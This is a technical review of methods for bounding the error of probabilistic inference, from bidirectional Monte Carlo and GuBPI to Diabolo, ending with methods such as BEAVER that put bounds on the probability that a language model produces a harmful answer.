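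A greater weakness is that the result is about the average gap, and a single measured gap can fail to reveal a serious fault. Suppose the posterior has two peaks with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the sampler reproduces the shape of both perfectly but reaches the smaller one only once in a million runs. Forward runs then nearly always return 0.9Z. A backward run returns 0.9Z if its exact sample comes from the larger peak, and about 100,000Z if it comes from the smaller one. The average gap is about 1.2 nats, but nine out of ten measured gaps are 0. If the sampler had this fault on every simulated dataset, we would need 44 datasets to have a 99% chance of noticing it. The estimate of Z would still be only 10% off. Close agreement between the bounds is therefore much stronger evidence that the estimate of Z is accurate than that the samples are.

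### From simulated data to real data

When someone looks out at real wet grass, nobody supplies the weather that caused it. The upper bound therefore has no guarantee on real data, and Grosse and colleagues proposed a protocol called BREAD to bridge the gap:

1. Fit the probabilistic model to the real data, and keep the estimated hyperparameters (settings such as the noise level).
2. Simulate a dataset with these hyperparameters and measure the gap on it.
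3. Run the forward sampler on both datasets with increasing numbers of steps, and check whether the two curves of lower bounds have a similar shape.

The last check is a visual comparison, and Grosse and colleagues write that they would prefer a stronger one. On a regression with real health data, the curves levelled off at about the same rate. But real data can contain things that the model seldom generates. For example, if a model allows for occasional bad readings, a robot's distance readings of 10.0, 10.1 and 50 metres can give a posterior with two peaks. Simulations in which bad readings are rare may contain no such case.

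Grosse and colleagues applied BREAD to Stan and WebPPL, two probabilistic programming systems, in which users write a probabilistic model as a program and the system does the inference. They compared two versions of the same matrix model, one that samples all the unknowns and one that sums out some of them by formula. Summing out made each step more effective but slower. The version that samples all the unknowns reached a given accuracy sooner in Stan, but summing out was far faster in WebPPL, so advice based on one system would have led users of the other to choose the slower version.

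Comparing the bounds also revealed a bug in WebPPL. Some backward estimates were well below the forward ones, which should almost never happen, and the cause was a faulty routine for sampling from a multivariate normal distribution. A clear violation like this is strong evidence of an error, but finding the bounds in the right order is little evidence that the code is correct.

### A trusted algorithm in place of the exact sample

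To work on real data directly, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2016), in *Quantifying the probable approximation error of probabilistic inference programs*, replace the exact posterior sample with the output of a reference algorithm that the user trusts, such as a very long run of a good sampler. They call the result the subjective divergence. If r is the reference's distribution and we can compute the probabilities in q, it equals

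D(r‖q) − D(r‖p) + D(q‖p).

With a perfect reference, r = p and this is the Jeffreys divergence. An imperfect reference still gives an upper bound on D(q‖p) if r is at least as close to the posterior p as to the tested distribution q, meaning D(r‖p) ≤ D(r‖q). Checking this condition requires the unknown posterior.

The minus sign is a problem because it lowers the score when the reference is bad. Grosse and colleagues give an example with one binary variable, which is 1 with probability 0.9 under the posterior, 0.5 under the sampler and 0.1 under the reference. The subjective divergence is −0.879, but the true Jeffreys divergence is +0.879. A sampler used as its own reference always scores 0, however wrong it is. They therefore regard the measure as a heuristic unless further assumptions hold.

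Subjective divergence has been a useful heuristic, at least for debugging. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka tested a sampler for a clustering model with 1,000 data points, and its subjective divergence got worse with more computation. The sampler turned out never to update the variance within clusters. Its samples still had a better average log-likelihood than those of a simpler sampler in the same test, so this more common measure might well not have revealed the problem.

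Their later method, *AIDE* (Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2017), is better justified. It estimates the Jeffreys divergence between the outputs of two algorithms, one of which serves as the gold standard. A sampler makes many internal random choices, and computing the probability of an output would require summing over all of them. AIDE instead runs a second program that proposes how the sampler might have arrived at a given output. Suppose a sampler draws 100 candidates from the prior and picks one with probability proportional to its likelihood. The second program puts the given output in a random position among 100 and draws the other 99 from the prior again. AIDE estimates the output's probability from such reconstructions.

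On average, the AIDE estimate is never below the true divergence between the two algorithms, and more reconstructions can only tighten it. The theorem requires no assumptions about the posterior. But AIDE only measures how far an algorithm is from the gold standard, so if both miss the same peak, AIDE won't detect it.

In one test, a sampler missed one of two peaks. AIDE detected this, while the sampler's marginal likelihood estimates suggested that it had nearly converged. This is expected because missing half of the posterior lowers the estimate by only ln 2, or 0.7 nats. On a problem with a known exact answer, AIDE gave nearly identical results with the exact posterior and with a good approximate gold standard. AIDE isn't yet practical for ordinary Markov chains, since nobody has a good way to reconstruct their early steps. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka recommend it for design work, where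 engineers have time to run a slow gold standard and want to know how much computation the fast version needs.

### SMCP3 and likelihood estimates on real data

Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a set of guesses, called particles. For each new observation, it extends every particle with a proposal, weights the particle by how well it fits, and copies particles in proportion to their weights. The product of the average weights from each step is an unbiased estimate of the marginal likelihood. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön, 2019) discusses how to use this estimate to evaluate inference.

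Better proposals give better estimates, but the usual weight formulas require the probability of each proposal. *SMCP3* (Lew, Matheos et al., 2023) removed this restriction, so a proposal can be a complicated program that makes its own random choices. The software derives the weights automatically, which matters because an error in a hand-derived formula could bias the estimate and invalidate the lower bound. The paper reports better marginal likelihood estimates with less computation in 3D object tracking, time series and clustering.

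MIT News' *Probabilistic AI that knows how well it’s working* describes the algorithms as estimating the accuracy of their own explanations. That is true only in a relative sense. If one algorithm's log estimates average −120 on a dataset and another's average −112, the bound on the second one's divergence from the posterior is 8 nats lower. But without an upper bound on ln Z, we can't tell whether the better algorithm is 0.1 or 50 nats from the posterior. CHAI's *SMCP3* (2023), a note from a research centre that took part in the work, discusses AI systems that ask people questions when unsure what those people want. Such a system would need a measure of how wrong its probabilities are, which a ranking of algorithms doesn't provide.

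*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) uses such methods to make language models' output meet given constraints. Small models outperformed models more than eight times larger, and the researchers attribute the gains to a better approximation of the posterior. This is good evidence that more accurate inference improves results, though it doesn't bound the error of any particular run.

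### Error bounds for variational inference

For variational methods, the lower bound on ln Z falls short by exactly D(q‖p). On the full sprinkler network, mean field gives a lower bound on Z of 0.290, while the true value is 0.448, so the divergence is 0.44 nats. However, users mostly want means and spreads, and a small divergence in this direction doesn't guarantee that these are accurate. Suppose the posterior puts probability 0.999 near 0 and 0.001 near one million, and the approximation covers only the part near 0. The divergence is then about 0.001 nats, but the mean is off by about 1,000.

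*Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2019) bounds the errors of the mean and uncertainty estimates. The bounds apply to real data and require only that both distributions have polynomial moments, meaning that averages of powers such as x² are finite. They can be calculated from quantities that variational software already computes, using some algebra and simple Monte Carlo estimates. The theorem is rigorous, but a calculated bound is only as good as these estimates. If they came from a thousand draws of the approximation in the example, the draws would all lie near 0 and would not reveal the distant part.

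### What an outsider could check

I would call most of these results calibrated measurements, because they depend on simulated data resembling real data or on the quality of a reference. The exception is the lower bound from a forward run, which holds on real data with a stated confidence. A recipient can check it by repeating the run, which takes as much computation as the original. As with approximate counts, the sender must not control the random bits. If the sender may have picked the best of 100 seeds, 99% confidence requires dividing the estimate by 10,000 instead of 100.

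The upper bound can reach the same standard where exact samples exist for real data. Grosse and colleagues suggested in 2015 that, for Ising models, these samples could come from coupling from the past, which an outsider can check. A proven upper bound on Z from another method would also limit D(q‖p) for a sampler, but it must be tight. Even if a WISH estimate were exactly right, its guaranteed upper bound would be 16 times too high, or 2.8 nats, so it could not rule out a sampler confined to a sixteenth of the posterior, which has a divergence of the same size.

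## Guaranteed bounds for probabilistic programs

Bidirectional Monte Carlo needs an exact posterior sample to give an upper bound on the marginal likelihood, and that bound holds only with high probability. If the probabilistic model is a small enough program, a tool can instead analyse its code and compute upper and lower bounds that hold with certainty.

A probabilistic program is ordinary code with two extra instructions, one that draws a random value and one that states an observation. The posterior it defines is the distribution of results we would get by running the program endlessly and discarding every run that contradicts an observation. The sprinkler network can be written this way in a few lines. Programs can also contain loops, so the number of random draws need not be fixed in advance.

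### Turning unexplored runs into an error bound

Consider a program that tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, counts the tails before that, and observes that the count is even. We want the posterior probability that the count is 0. There are infinitely many possible runs, and suppose we have explored only the first few:

| Count | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | accepted |
| 1 | 1/4 | rejected |
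| 2 | 1/8 | accepted |
| 3 or more | 1/8 | unexplored |

The accepted runs have a total probability, or mass, of 5/8. If the program accepts all the unexplored runs and none of them returns 0, the answer is (1/2)/(5/8 + 1/8) = 2/3. If it accepts them all and every one returns 0, the answer is (1/2 + 1/8)/(5/8 + 1/8) = 5/6. Any other behaviour of the unexplored runs gives a value in between, so the posterior probability lies between 2/3 and 5/6. The true value is 3/4. (Anyone who reads the code can see that the unexplored runs never return 0, which lowers the upper bound to 4/5, but the basic method doesn't rely on this.)

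With accepted mass A and unexplored mass r, the interval has width r/(A + r). Exploring counts up to 10 narrows the interval to between 0.7496 and 0.7504. Narrow bounds are harder to get when observations are rare. If the program accepts only one run in a million, the unexplored mass must be far below a millionth for the bounds to be useful.

### Interval arithmetic in GuBPI

This accounting fails for programs that draw real numbers, because any finite list of runs has probability zero. Observations of real-valued measurements cause another problem, because they multiply a run's weight by a probability density instead of accepting or rejecting the run. The density can exceed 1, so unexplored runs with little probability may still carry a lot of weight.

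Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, solve both problems with a tool called GuBPI. Their main example is a lost pedestrian who starts between 0 and 3 km from home on a long road. The pedestrian repeatedly walks a random distance of up to 1 km in a random direction until reaching home. A step counter then shows a total of 1.1 km, with a standard error of 0.1 km. The goal is to infer the pedestrian's starting point from this reading.

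GuBPI runs the program on intervals instead of single numbers. Suppose the start is between 0.3 and 0.6 km from home, and the first step is between 0.9 and 1 km long and goes towards home. These draws have a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.005. Interval arithmetic shows that the pedestrian always gets home in this one step, having walked 0.9 to 1 km. The density of a 1.1 km reading is then between 0.54 and 2.42, so these runs contribute between 0.0027 and 0.0121 to the total weight. Splitting the step-length interval in half narrows the bounds to 0.0046 and 0.0093.

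For any set U of return values, such as "started within 1 km of home", the bounds are

- lower(U) = Σ (probability of the box) × (its smallest weight), over boxes whose return values all lie in U
- upper(U) = Σ (probability of the box) × (its largest weight), over boxes with at least one possible return value in U

A box with starting points from 0.9 to 1.2 km therefore adds nothing to the lower bound but counts fully towards the upper bound. Combining these bounds with bounds on the total weight (the marginal likelihood) gives bounds on the posterior.

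The soundness theorem guarantees that the true value lies between the two sums, provided that the boxes in the lower sum don't overlap and the boxes in the upper sum cover almost all runs. A completeness theorem guarantees that suitable boxes bring the bounds as close to the true value as desired. It requires that the program end with probability 1, that its arithmetic be reasonably well behaved, and that each random value appear at most once in any one condition, weight or return value. The last requirement is needed because interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of s in s − s as independent. If s lies between 0.4 and 0.5, it computes a range from −0.1 to 0.1, although s − s is always 0, and splitting the interval never reduces the range to a single point. The upper bound may also need infinitely many boxes.

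GuBPI first separates the program into paths by symbolic execution. It gives each random draw a name instead of a value, follows both branches of every condition, and records the conditions and weights that apply on each path. Each finished path is an integral over the named draws. If the conditions are linear, GuBPI can compute the volumes of the resulting regions. It can then split the range of a whole expression, such as the sum of two step lengths, which usually takes far fewer pieces than splitting the range of each draw.

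A loop or recursion can produce infinitely many paths, so GuBPI stops at a chosen depth and replaces the rest with two intervals from a type system, one for the return value and one for the weight. In the pedestrian example, these intervals allow the remaining walk to add between 0 and infinity to the distance and leave the weight unchanged. Such bounds are crude but often sufficient. A pedestrian who has already walked 2 km will walk at least 2 km in total, which makes a reading of 1.1 km so unlikely that the weight is at most about 10⁻¹⁷. The bounds on the weight are looser for paths with many small steps. After 0.9 km, the total could still be 1.1 km, so the weight could be anything from 0 to 3.99.

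### Benchmarks and the wrong answer from Pyro

Beutner and colleagues compared GuBPI with an earlier tool on 18 queries about programs without observations. GuBPI's intervals were at most 0.0002 wide in 14 cases, and it took between 0.2 and 124 seconds. The earlier tool was mostly faster but less precise, as these three queries show:

| Program | Earlier tool | Time | GuBPI | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
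| tug-of-war, first query | 0.6126 to 0.6227 | 1.3 s | 0.6134 to 0.6135 | 0.7 s |
| herman-3 | 0.3750 to 0.4091 | 0.5 s | 0.3749 to 0.3751 | 124 s |
| ex-fig6, fourth query | 0.4400 to 3.0956 | 4.0 s | 0.8682 to 0.9666 | 27 s |

GuBPI could not handle every program in the original collection, because the number of paths can double with each condition.

Exact solvers are preferable where they work. PSI, a solver based on computer algebra, took at most 0.14 seconds on each of 12 discrete programs, and GuBPI found the same answers in at most 1.9 seconds. PSI's collection also contained programs with loops cut off at a fixed depth. In one of them, the cut-off at 10 created a spike there that the original program's posterior doesn't have. GuBPI took between 21 and 192 seconds to bound the posterior of each of six programs with unbounded loops or recursion.

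The pedestrian program was much harder, partly because the average length of its runs is infinite. Beutner and colleagues first tried two standard samplers. Importance sampling draws from the prior and weights the results. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which they ran in the probabilistic programming system Pyro, is a Markov chain method that uses gradients to make long moves. The two histograms clearly disagreed. After 84 minutes, GuBPI produced bounds tight enough to rule out Pyro's histogram. The importance samples fell within the bounds, which makes them plausible but doesn't prove them right.

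For comparison, Pyro took about an hour to produce its 10,000 wrong samples. Simulation-based calibration, a statistical test that runs the sampler on many simulated datasets, was still inconclusive after 32 hours. Beutner and colleagues estimated that a conclusive result would take more than 300 hours.

Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024) later explained the cause in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*. Pyro's implementation seems to assume that every run makes the same number of random draws, but the pedestrian program makes two draws per step and takes a varying number of steps. Pyro's documentation did not mention this assumption.

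### Residual mass

Zaiser and colleagues developed two faster methods for a narrower class of programs and implemented them in a tool, Diabolo. Variables in these programs must be nonnegative whole numbers, and observations must accept or reject a run outright. The language has no continuous distributions and no built-in multiplication.

The residual mass method, used in the coin example, runs each loop for a fixed number of rounds, computes the probabilities exactly, and treats any mass still in a loop as unexplored. The resulting bounds are valid for every program in the language. If the program ends with probability 1, they converge to the true posterior as the number of rounds grows.

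The published formula is looser than necessary. It bounds the numerator and the denominator separately, so its upper bound counts the unexplored runs as accepted in the numerator but rejected in the denominator. For the coin, this gives an upper bound of (1/2 + 1/8)/(5/8) = 1 instead of 5/6. The difference vanishes as the unexplored mass shrinks.

The residual mass method is very fast. One test program encodes a puzzle in which someone throws a die until it shows a 6, and we learn that every throw was even. The average number of throws is then 1.5, because a long series would probably have included an odd number. Most people answer 3, as if the die had only the faces 2, 4 and 6. GuBPI took 156 seconds to bound the distribution of the number of throws, and the residual mass method produced the same bounds in 0.0008 seconds. GuBPI spends much of its time on machinery for continuous draws, which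 this program doesn't use.

### Geometric bounds on means and tails

Residual mass cannot give an upper bound on an average. In the coin example, the unexplored eighth of the mass might be at a count of 3 or a billion, and the method doesn't distinguish between them. The second method finds an upper bound on the whole distribution by showing that the mass inside the loop shrinks from round to round.

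For the coin loop, let ν assign the mass 0.6ⁿ to each count n. The loop starts with mass 1 at count 0, which ν covers because 0.6⁰ = 1. In each round, half of the mass stays in the loop and its count rises by one, which turns 0.6ⁿ into

½ × 0.6ⁿ⁻¹ = (5/6) × 0.6ⁿ.

The mass in the loop is therefore at most ν in the first round, (5/6)ν in the second, (25/36)ν in the third, and so on, for a total of at most 6ν. Half of the mass leaves the loop in each round, so the probability of ending with count n is at most 3 × 0.6ⁿ. Dividing by the accepted mass of 5/8 bounds the posterior probability of n by 4.8 × 0.6ⁿ. Zaiser and colleagues call ν a contraction invariant.

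The bound is useless for n = 0 but falls quickly as n grows. It also implies that the average count before conditioning is at most 11.25. The true average is 1, and the best invariant of this simple form gives a bound of 11.09. Running the loop exactly for 50 rounds and applying an invariant only to what remains lowers the bound on the average to 1.000037.

Diabolo searches for invariants that can take any shape up to some threshold and must shrink by a constant factor per step beyond it. This turns the search into a system of polynomial inequalities. Such systems are decidable but hard to solve, and exact solvers handled only the simplest ones. Diabolo therefore finds a candidate solution with a numerical optimizer and then checks it in exact rational arithmetic.

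No such bound exists if the tail of the distribution or of the running time shrinks more slowly than exponentially. A random walk that stops at 0 has a bound if it drifts towards 0, but not if it is equally likely to go either way. The method is also poor at tracking variables that change together. If a program raises two counters by the same random amount and then lowers both until they reach 0, Diabolo still reports a tail for each, even though both end at 0.

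Zaiser and colleagues tested the method on 43 programs with loops, after removing 27 that their language could not express. Diabolo found bounds for 37 of them (86%), taking at most 3 seconds for each. Of the other six, five have no geometric bound and one ran out of time. The 24 successes on the 29 programs from other collections are better evidence, because the remaining 14 programs were the researchers' own. To their knowledge, no earlier tool could automatically bound both the averages and the tails of 18 of the 37 programs.

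*Static Posterior Inference of Bayesian Probabilistic Programming via Polynomial Solving* (2023) keeps continuous distributions and avoids GuBPI's growing number of paths by fitting polynomial bounds to the program. Polynomial bounds are usually tight only over a limited range, so the method first restricts the program's values to one. The computation it needs grows combinatorially with the degree of the polynomials. Zaiser and colleagues write that the method is at most 15 times as fast as GuBPI, but they could not run it because it depends on proprietary software.

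### How the bounds widen with dimension

If GuBPI divides the range of each of n random draws into k slices, it gets kⁿ boxes. A limit of a million boxes allows 1,000 slices per draw for two draws, 10 for six and only 2 for twenty. If the draws are uniform between 0 and 1 and the weight is their product, the upper bound on the total weight is ((k + 1)/(k − 1))ⁿ times the lower bound. That ratio is 1.004 for two draws, 3.3 for six and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

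The measured times follow the same pattern. On a mixture of two bell curves, GuBPI took 39 seconds in one dimension and four hours in two. Simulation-based calibration, a statistical test, took an hour and an hour and a half respectively, so it was already faster than GuBPI in two dimensions. Beutner and colleagues recommend GuBPI mainly for testing inference software on small examples.

Diabolo's bounds on averages also get looser as the number of dimensions grows. For random walks that drift towards 0, the bounds on the average were 1.999 to 2.542 in one dimension and 7.4 to 100 in two. In three dimensions they were 9.4 to 685,000 after nearly five minutes, though Diabolo ran the loop for only 30 rounds in this case instead of 70.

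### What a recipient has to trust

Unlike the CPOG tools for exact counting, GuBPI and Diabolo don't output a proof that a separate program can check, so anyone who relies on their bounds has to trust their code.

The comparison with the earlier tool illustrates the risk, because the two tools' intervals don't overlap on four of the 18 queries, although both sets of bounds are supposed to be guaranteed. Either one tool was wrong or the two were not computing the same quantity. Beutner and colleagues point out three of these conflicts and report that a simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI's bounds.

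Contraction invariants would make good certificates. For the coin, the numbers 0.6 and 5/6 are enough, and checking them takes one line of algebra, no matter how long it took to find them. Diabolo already does this check internally, but a separate checker would have to derive the inequalities from the program again. For GuBPI, the certificate would be the list of boxes, which could be very long.

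Two papers from 2025 use short arguments of this kind for more complicated programs. *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (2025) covers programs that act on their own probabilities, such as one that treats a patient until the probability of illness is low enough. Running a loop for more rounds gives better lower bounds on an average, while an upper bound needs only a guess that passes a test after a single round. In the coin loop, we can guess that a count of x will end at x + 1 on average. The loop stops at x with probability 1/2, and otherwise continues from x + 1, for which the guess is x + 2. The average of x and x + 2 is x + 1, so the guess passes, and the average count from 0 is at most 1, which is also its exact value.

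In *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) bound posterior probabilities of how a program behaves over time, even if it runs forever. An example is the probability that a variable stays at 1 throughout, given later observations. Their tool, TPInfer, splits such a property into events that must eventually stop and events that must keep recurring, and bounds each with a stochastic barrier certificate. In its classic form, this is a nonnegative function of the program's state that never rises on average and is at least 1 in every bad state. The probability of ever reaching a bad state is then at most the function's starting value. For example, suppose a random walk goes up by 1 with probability 1/4 and down by 1 with probability 3/4, and the bad state is 10. The function 3ˣ⁻¹⁰ stays constant on average, since 1/4 ×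 3 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1. A walk that starts at 1 therefore reaches 10 with probability at most 3⁻⁹, or about one in 20,000.

The meaning of an observation is also part of the trusted base. A real-valued measurement has probability 0 of taking any exact value. Discarding every run that contradicts it would therefore discard them all, so a language needs another rule. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (Saad, 2026) shows that two common rules can disagree with sound statistical reasoning. One weights runs by a density, as GuBPI does, and the other accepts runs close to the observed value and lets the tolerance shrink to 0. Saad derives a version of Bayes' rule that covers loops, branches and mixtures of discrete and continuous values, and that existing inference algorithms can use.

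The choice of rule can greatly change the posterior. Suppose X and Y are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and observed to be equal. If the program accepts runs in which the difference X − Y is nearly 0, the posterior probability that X exceeds 1/2 approaches 1/2. If it accepts runs in which the ratio Y/X is nearly 1, the probability approaches 3/4, because the same tolerance on the ratio allows a larger difference when X is large. A tool could prove tight bounds around either value.

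## Bounding the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer

A language model is also a probabilistic program. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every next token (a word or part of a word), draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The prompt and the decoding rule determine a distribution over answers. The decoding rule includes a length limit and a temperature, which controls how often unlikely tokens are drawn. We want to know the probability p that an answer is harmful according to some judge, which can be a list of forbidden words, another neural network or a person.

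Language models avoid two familiar obstacles to probabilistic inference. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the probabilities of all answers already add up to 1 and there is no partition function to compute. Each run also produces an exact, independent sample, without a Markov chain that might get stuck. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁶⁴⁰ sequences of 128 tokens, and the harmful ones may have a very small total probability. Even a very small probability can matter because people query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. If one answer in a million is harmful, a billion queries produce about 1,000 harmful answers.

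### What harmless samples can prove

Suppose we sample 1,000 answers to one prompt and the judge finds them all harmless. If p were 0.3%, this would happen with a probability of 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.3%. This is the simplest case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. If x of n answers are harmful, the upper limit is the value of p at which x or fewer harmful answers would have a probability of 5%:

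Σ (over k from 0 to x) C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n answers. The lower limit comes from the same equation for x or more harmful answers. With one harmful answer in 1,000, the upper limit is 0.47% and the lower limit 0.005%. With none, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n, and the lower limit is 0.

These limits are one-sided, like the one in *From Deferral to Learning* (2025), a paper on cascades of language models. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, which raises the upper limit for 1,000 harmless answers to 0.37%.

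An upper bound of one in a million requires about 3 million answers to the same prompt, all of them harmless. If one is harmful, the tester needs 4.7 million. Even if the true probability is one in ten million, about a quarter of tests with 3 million answers will contain a harmful one.

The 95% confidence level also assumes that the tester fixes the number of samples in advance and, as with approximate counts, doesn't pick the best of several runs. If p is 0.3%, a tester would need about 20 runs of 1,000 answers, on average, to get one with no harmful answers.

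### Searching the tree of answers

Sampling gives a useful lower bound only after harmful answers have turned up. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for them instead. They treat the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token, and the probability of reaching a point is the product of the probabilities along the way. Suppose a search has divided the tree like this:

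| Part of the tree | Probability |
|---|---|
| complete answers, judged harmless | 0.900 |
| beginnings of answers, judged harmful | 0.002 |
| everything unexplored | 0.098 |

The probability of harm is then at least 0.002 and at most 0.1, calculated as for the unexplored runs of a program. Nazeri and colleagues use only the lower bound. They assume that a harmful beginning stays harmful however the answer continues, so they add its whole probability to the bound as soon as the judge labels it harmful.

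The search compares the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless example answers, and favours probable beginnings whose activations resemble those of the harmful examples. It uses half of its budget to branch out in this way and the other half to extend the most promising beginnings with the most likely next tokens. If the activations are a poor guide, the search finds less and the bound is weaker but still valid.

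Nazeri and colleagues ran seven experiments on three models, with answers of up to 128 tokens. Each experiment took about an hour on one Nvidia H100 processor, including all the temperatures they tried. The table shows the results at temperature 1, considering the 20 likeliest tokens at each step:

| Model | Subject of the prompt | Harmful share of samples | 95% interval from sampling | Lower bound from the search |
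|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | explosives, for peaceful use | 0 | 0 to 28% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | explosives | 0 | 0 to 5% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | breaking into Wi-Fi | 0 | 0 to 9% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | bank robbery | 0 | 0 to 12% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | explosives | 0 | 0 to 7% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | bank robbery | 2.5% | 0.06% to 13% | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | breaking into Wi-Fi | 10% | 2.7% to 24% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

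The search found a positive lower bound in all seven cases, while sampling found one in only two. But both methods were limited to 1,000 tokens. Judging by the width of the intervals, that was enough for only about 11 sampled answers from Phi-4 and at most about 70 in the other experiments.

The last two rows show how loose the search's bounds can be. In the Wi-Fi experiment, a tenth of the sampled answers were harmful, but the search proved only that the probability of harm was at least 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. A tiny lower bound is therefore not evidence that harmful answers are rare. The bounds also depend heavily on the decoding rule. For Llama 3.1 8B and explosives, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 reduces the bound from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻³³.

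Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful answers they found that the model "cannot be certified for safety", which is true if safety means a probability of exactly zero. But if Phi-4's harm probability really were 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, a billion queries a day would produce a harmful answer about once every 90 years.

The search also returns the harmful answers it found, with their probabilities, and this list would make a good certificate. A checker would confirm that no entry is the beginning of another, recompute each probability with the model, and run the judge on each answer. It would also catch double counting, which the published pseudocode allows because its second phase never removes an answer it has already counted. The code used in the experiments may well handle this correctly.

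### Bounds from above

A lower bound can prove that a model is too dangerous for a user, for example if the probability of harm is at least 1% and the user can accept only 0.1%. But a lower bound of one in ten million is compatible with a true probability of 50%, so only an upper bound can support a claim of safety.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes both bounds by adding up exact probabilities. Its algorithm always continues with the most probable unresolved part of the tree. If this is the beginning of an answer, one pass through the model gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If it is a complete answer, the judge labels it. The algorithm can stop at any time with valid bounds, and the gap between them is the total probability of everything still unresolved.

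Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration can resolve every beginning of an answer with a probability above a chosen tolerance in fewer passes. Any method that does so must explore all of these beginnings, and theirs explores only those. At each length, fewer than 1,000 beginnings can have a probability above 0.001, so answers of up to 32 tokens need fewer than 32,000 passes at that tolerance. The experiments allowed up to 2,500 passes and used an average of 538 for toxic language and 1,139 for insecure code.

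They tested five models with 300 prompts for each of three kinds of violation, and deliberately chose prompts likely to provoke one. They called a prompt risky if the probability of a violation was provably above 10%, safe if it was provably at most 10%, and open otherwise. The results for toxic language were:

| Model | Average bounds on the probability of toxic language | Risky | Safe | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
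| Qwen3-4B | 9% to 32% | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21% to 43% | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% to over 99% | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68% to 97% | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% to 98% | 279 | 1 | 20 |

Verifying a prompt took about two minutes with 32 prompts running at once. As a baseline, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled complete answers and added up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxic language, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as the baseline did, with less than a quarter as many passes.

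The BEAVER paper also compares BEAVER with its own implementation of the search by Nazeri and colleagues, on 50 prompts per task and two of the models. With the same budget per prompt, that search proved 6 prompts risky for toxic language on one model and 20 on the other, while BEAVER proved 8 and 47. The 10% threshold doesn't suit a method for very rare harm, so this comparison is weak evidence of how the two would do on well-behaved models.

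A 10% chance of harm is a lenient threshold for safety, and BEAVER's upper bounds are far above one in a million. Reducing the tolerance tenfold multiplied the number of passes by five to seven. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average number of passes from 219 to 6,126, and the gap between the bounds still averaged 15 percentage points. To save memory, the algorithm also skips the least likely tokens and counts their probability as unresolved, which alone leaves about 2% unresolved on average for toxic language and insecure code.

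Long answers are a more fundamental problem. The judge can sometimes classify an answer as harmful from its beginning, but it needs the complete answer to classify it as harmless. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step. The most likely 32-token answer then has a probability of 3%, but the most likely 128-token answer has a probability of about one in 700,000. With a tolerance of 0.001, the algorithm would never complete an answer of more than about 65 tokens. If all answers were longer than this, the upper bound on harm would stay at 100%, even for a model that never gives a harmful answer. When the answers were email addresses of at most 16 tokens, the average lower and upper bounds for Qwen3-4B were 48.3% and 48.7%.

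Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, make this worse. Wadhwa and colleagues sample the chains and compute bounds only for the short answer that follows each one. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on insecure code, the answer was provably risky after 49% of the chains whose draft had passed the judge. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line.

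These bounds are deterministic, but they require access to the model's token probabilities and trust in its floating-point arithmetic. Wadhwa and colleagues mention that the probabilities vary slightly from run to run.

### Estimates without a certificate

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate, but do not bound, how often small language models output a particular token on random inputs. The models always choose the most likely token, and the probabilities range from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Some of their methods search for inputs that produce the token, then correct for sampling those inputs more often than they would occur at random. Another splits the model's internal activations into two components and recombines them as if they were independent, which turns 1,000 observed activations into a million artificial ones.

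*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes how these methods fail. The search often finds no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of exactly 0, which a user could mistake for evidence that the model is safe. The recombination method avoids this but tends to overestimate the probability because the components aren't independent. Wu and Hilton's evaluation also adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

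Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, six stages that each have a probability of 1/10 give a combined probability of one in a million. In theory such an estimate is unbiased, but theirs relies on an approximate distribution of the model's activations. The best method depended on how heavily Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates. Overestimating can be an advantage when missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

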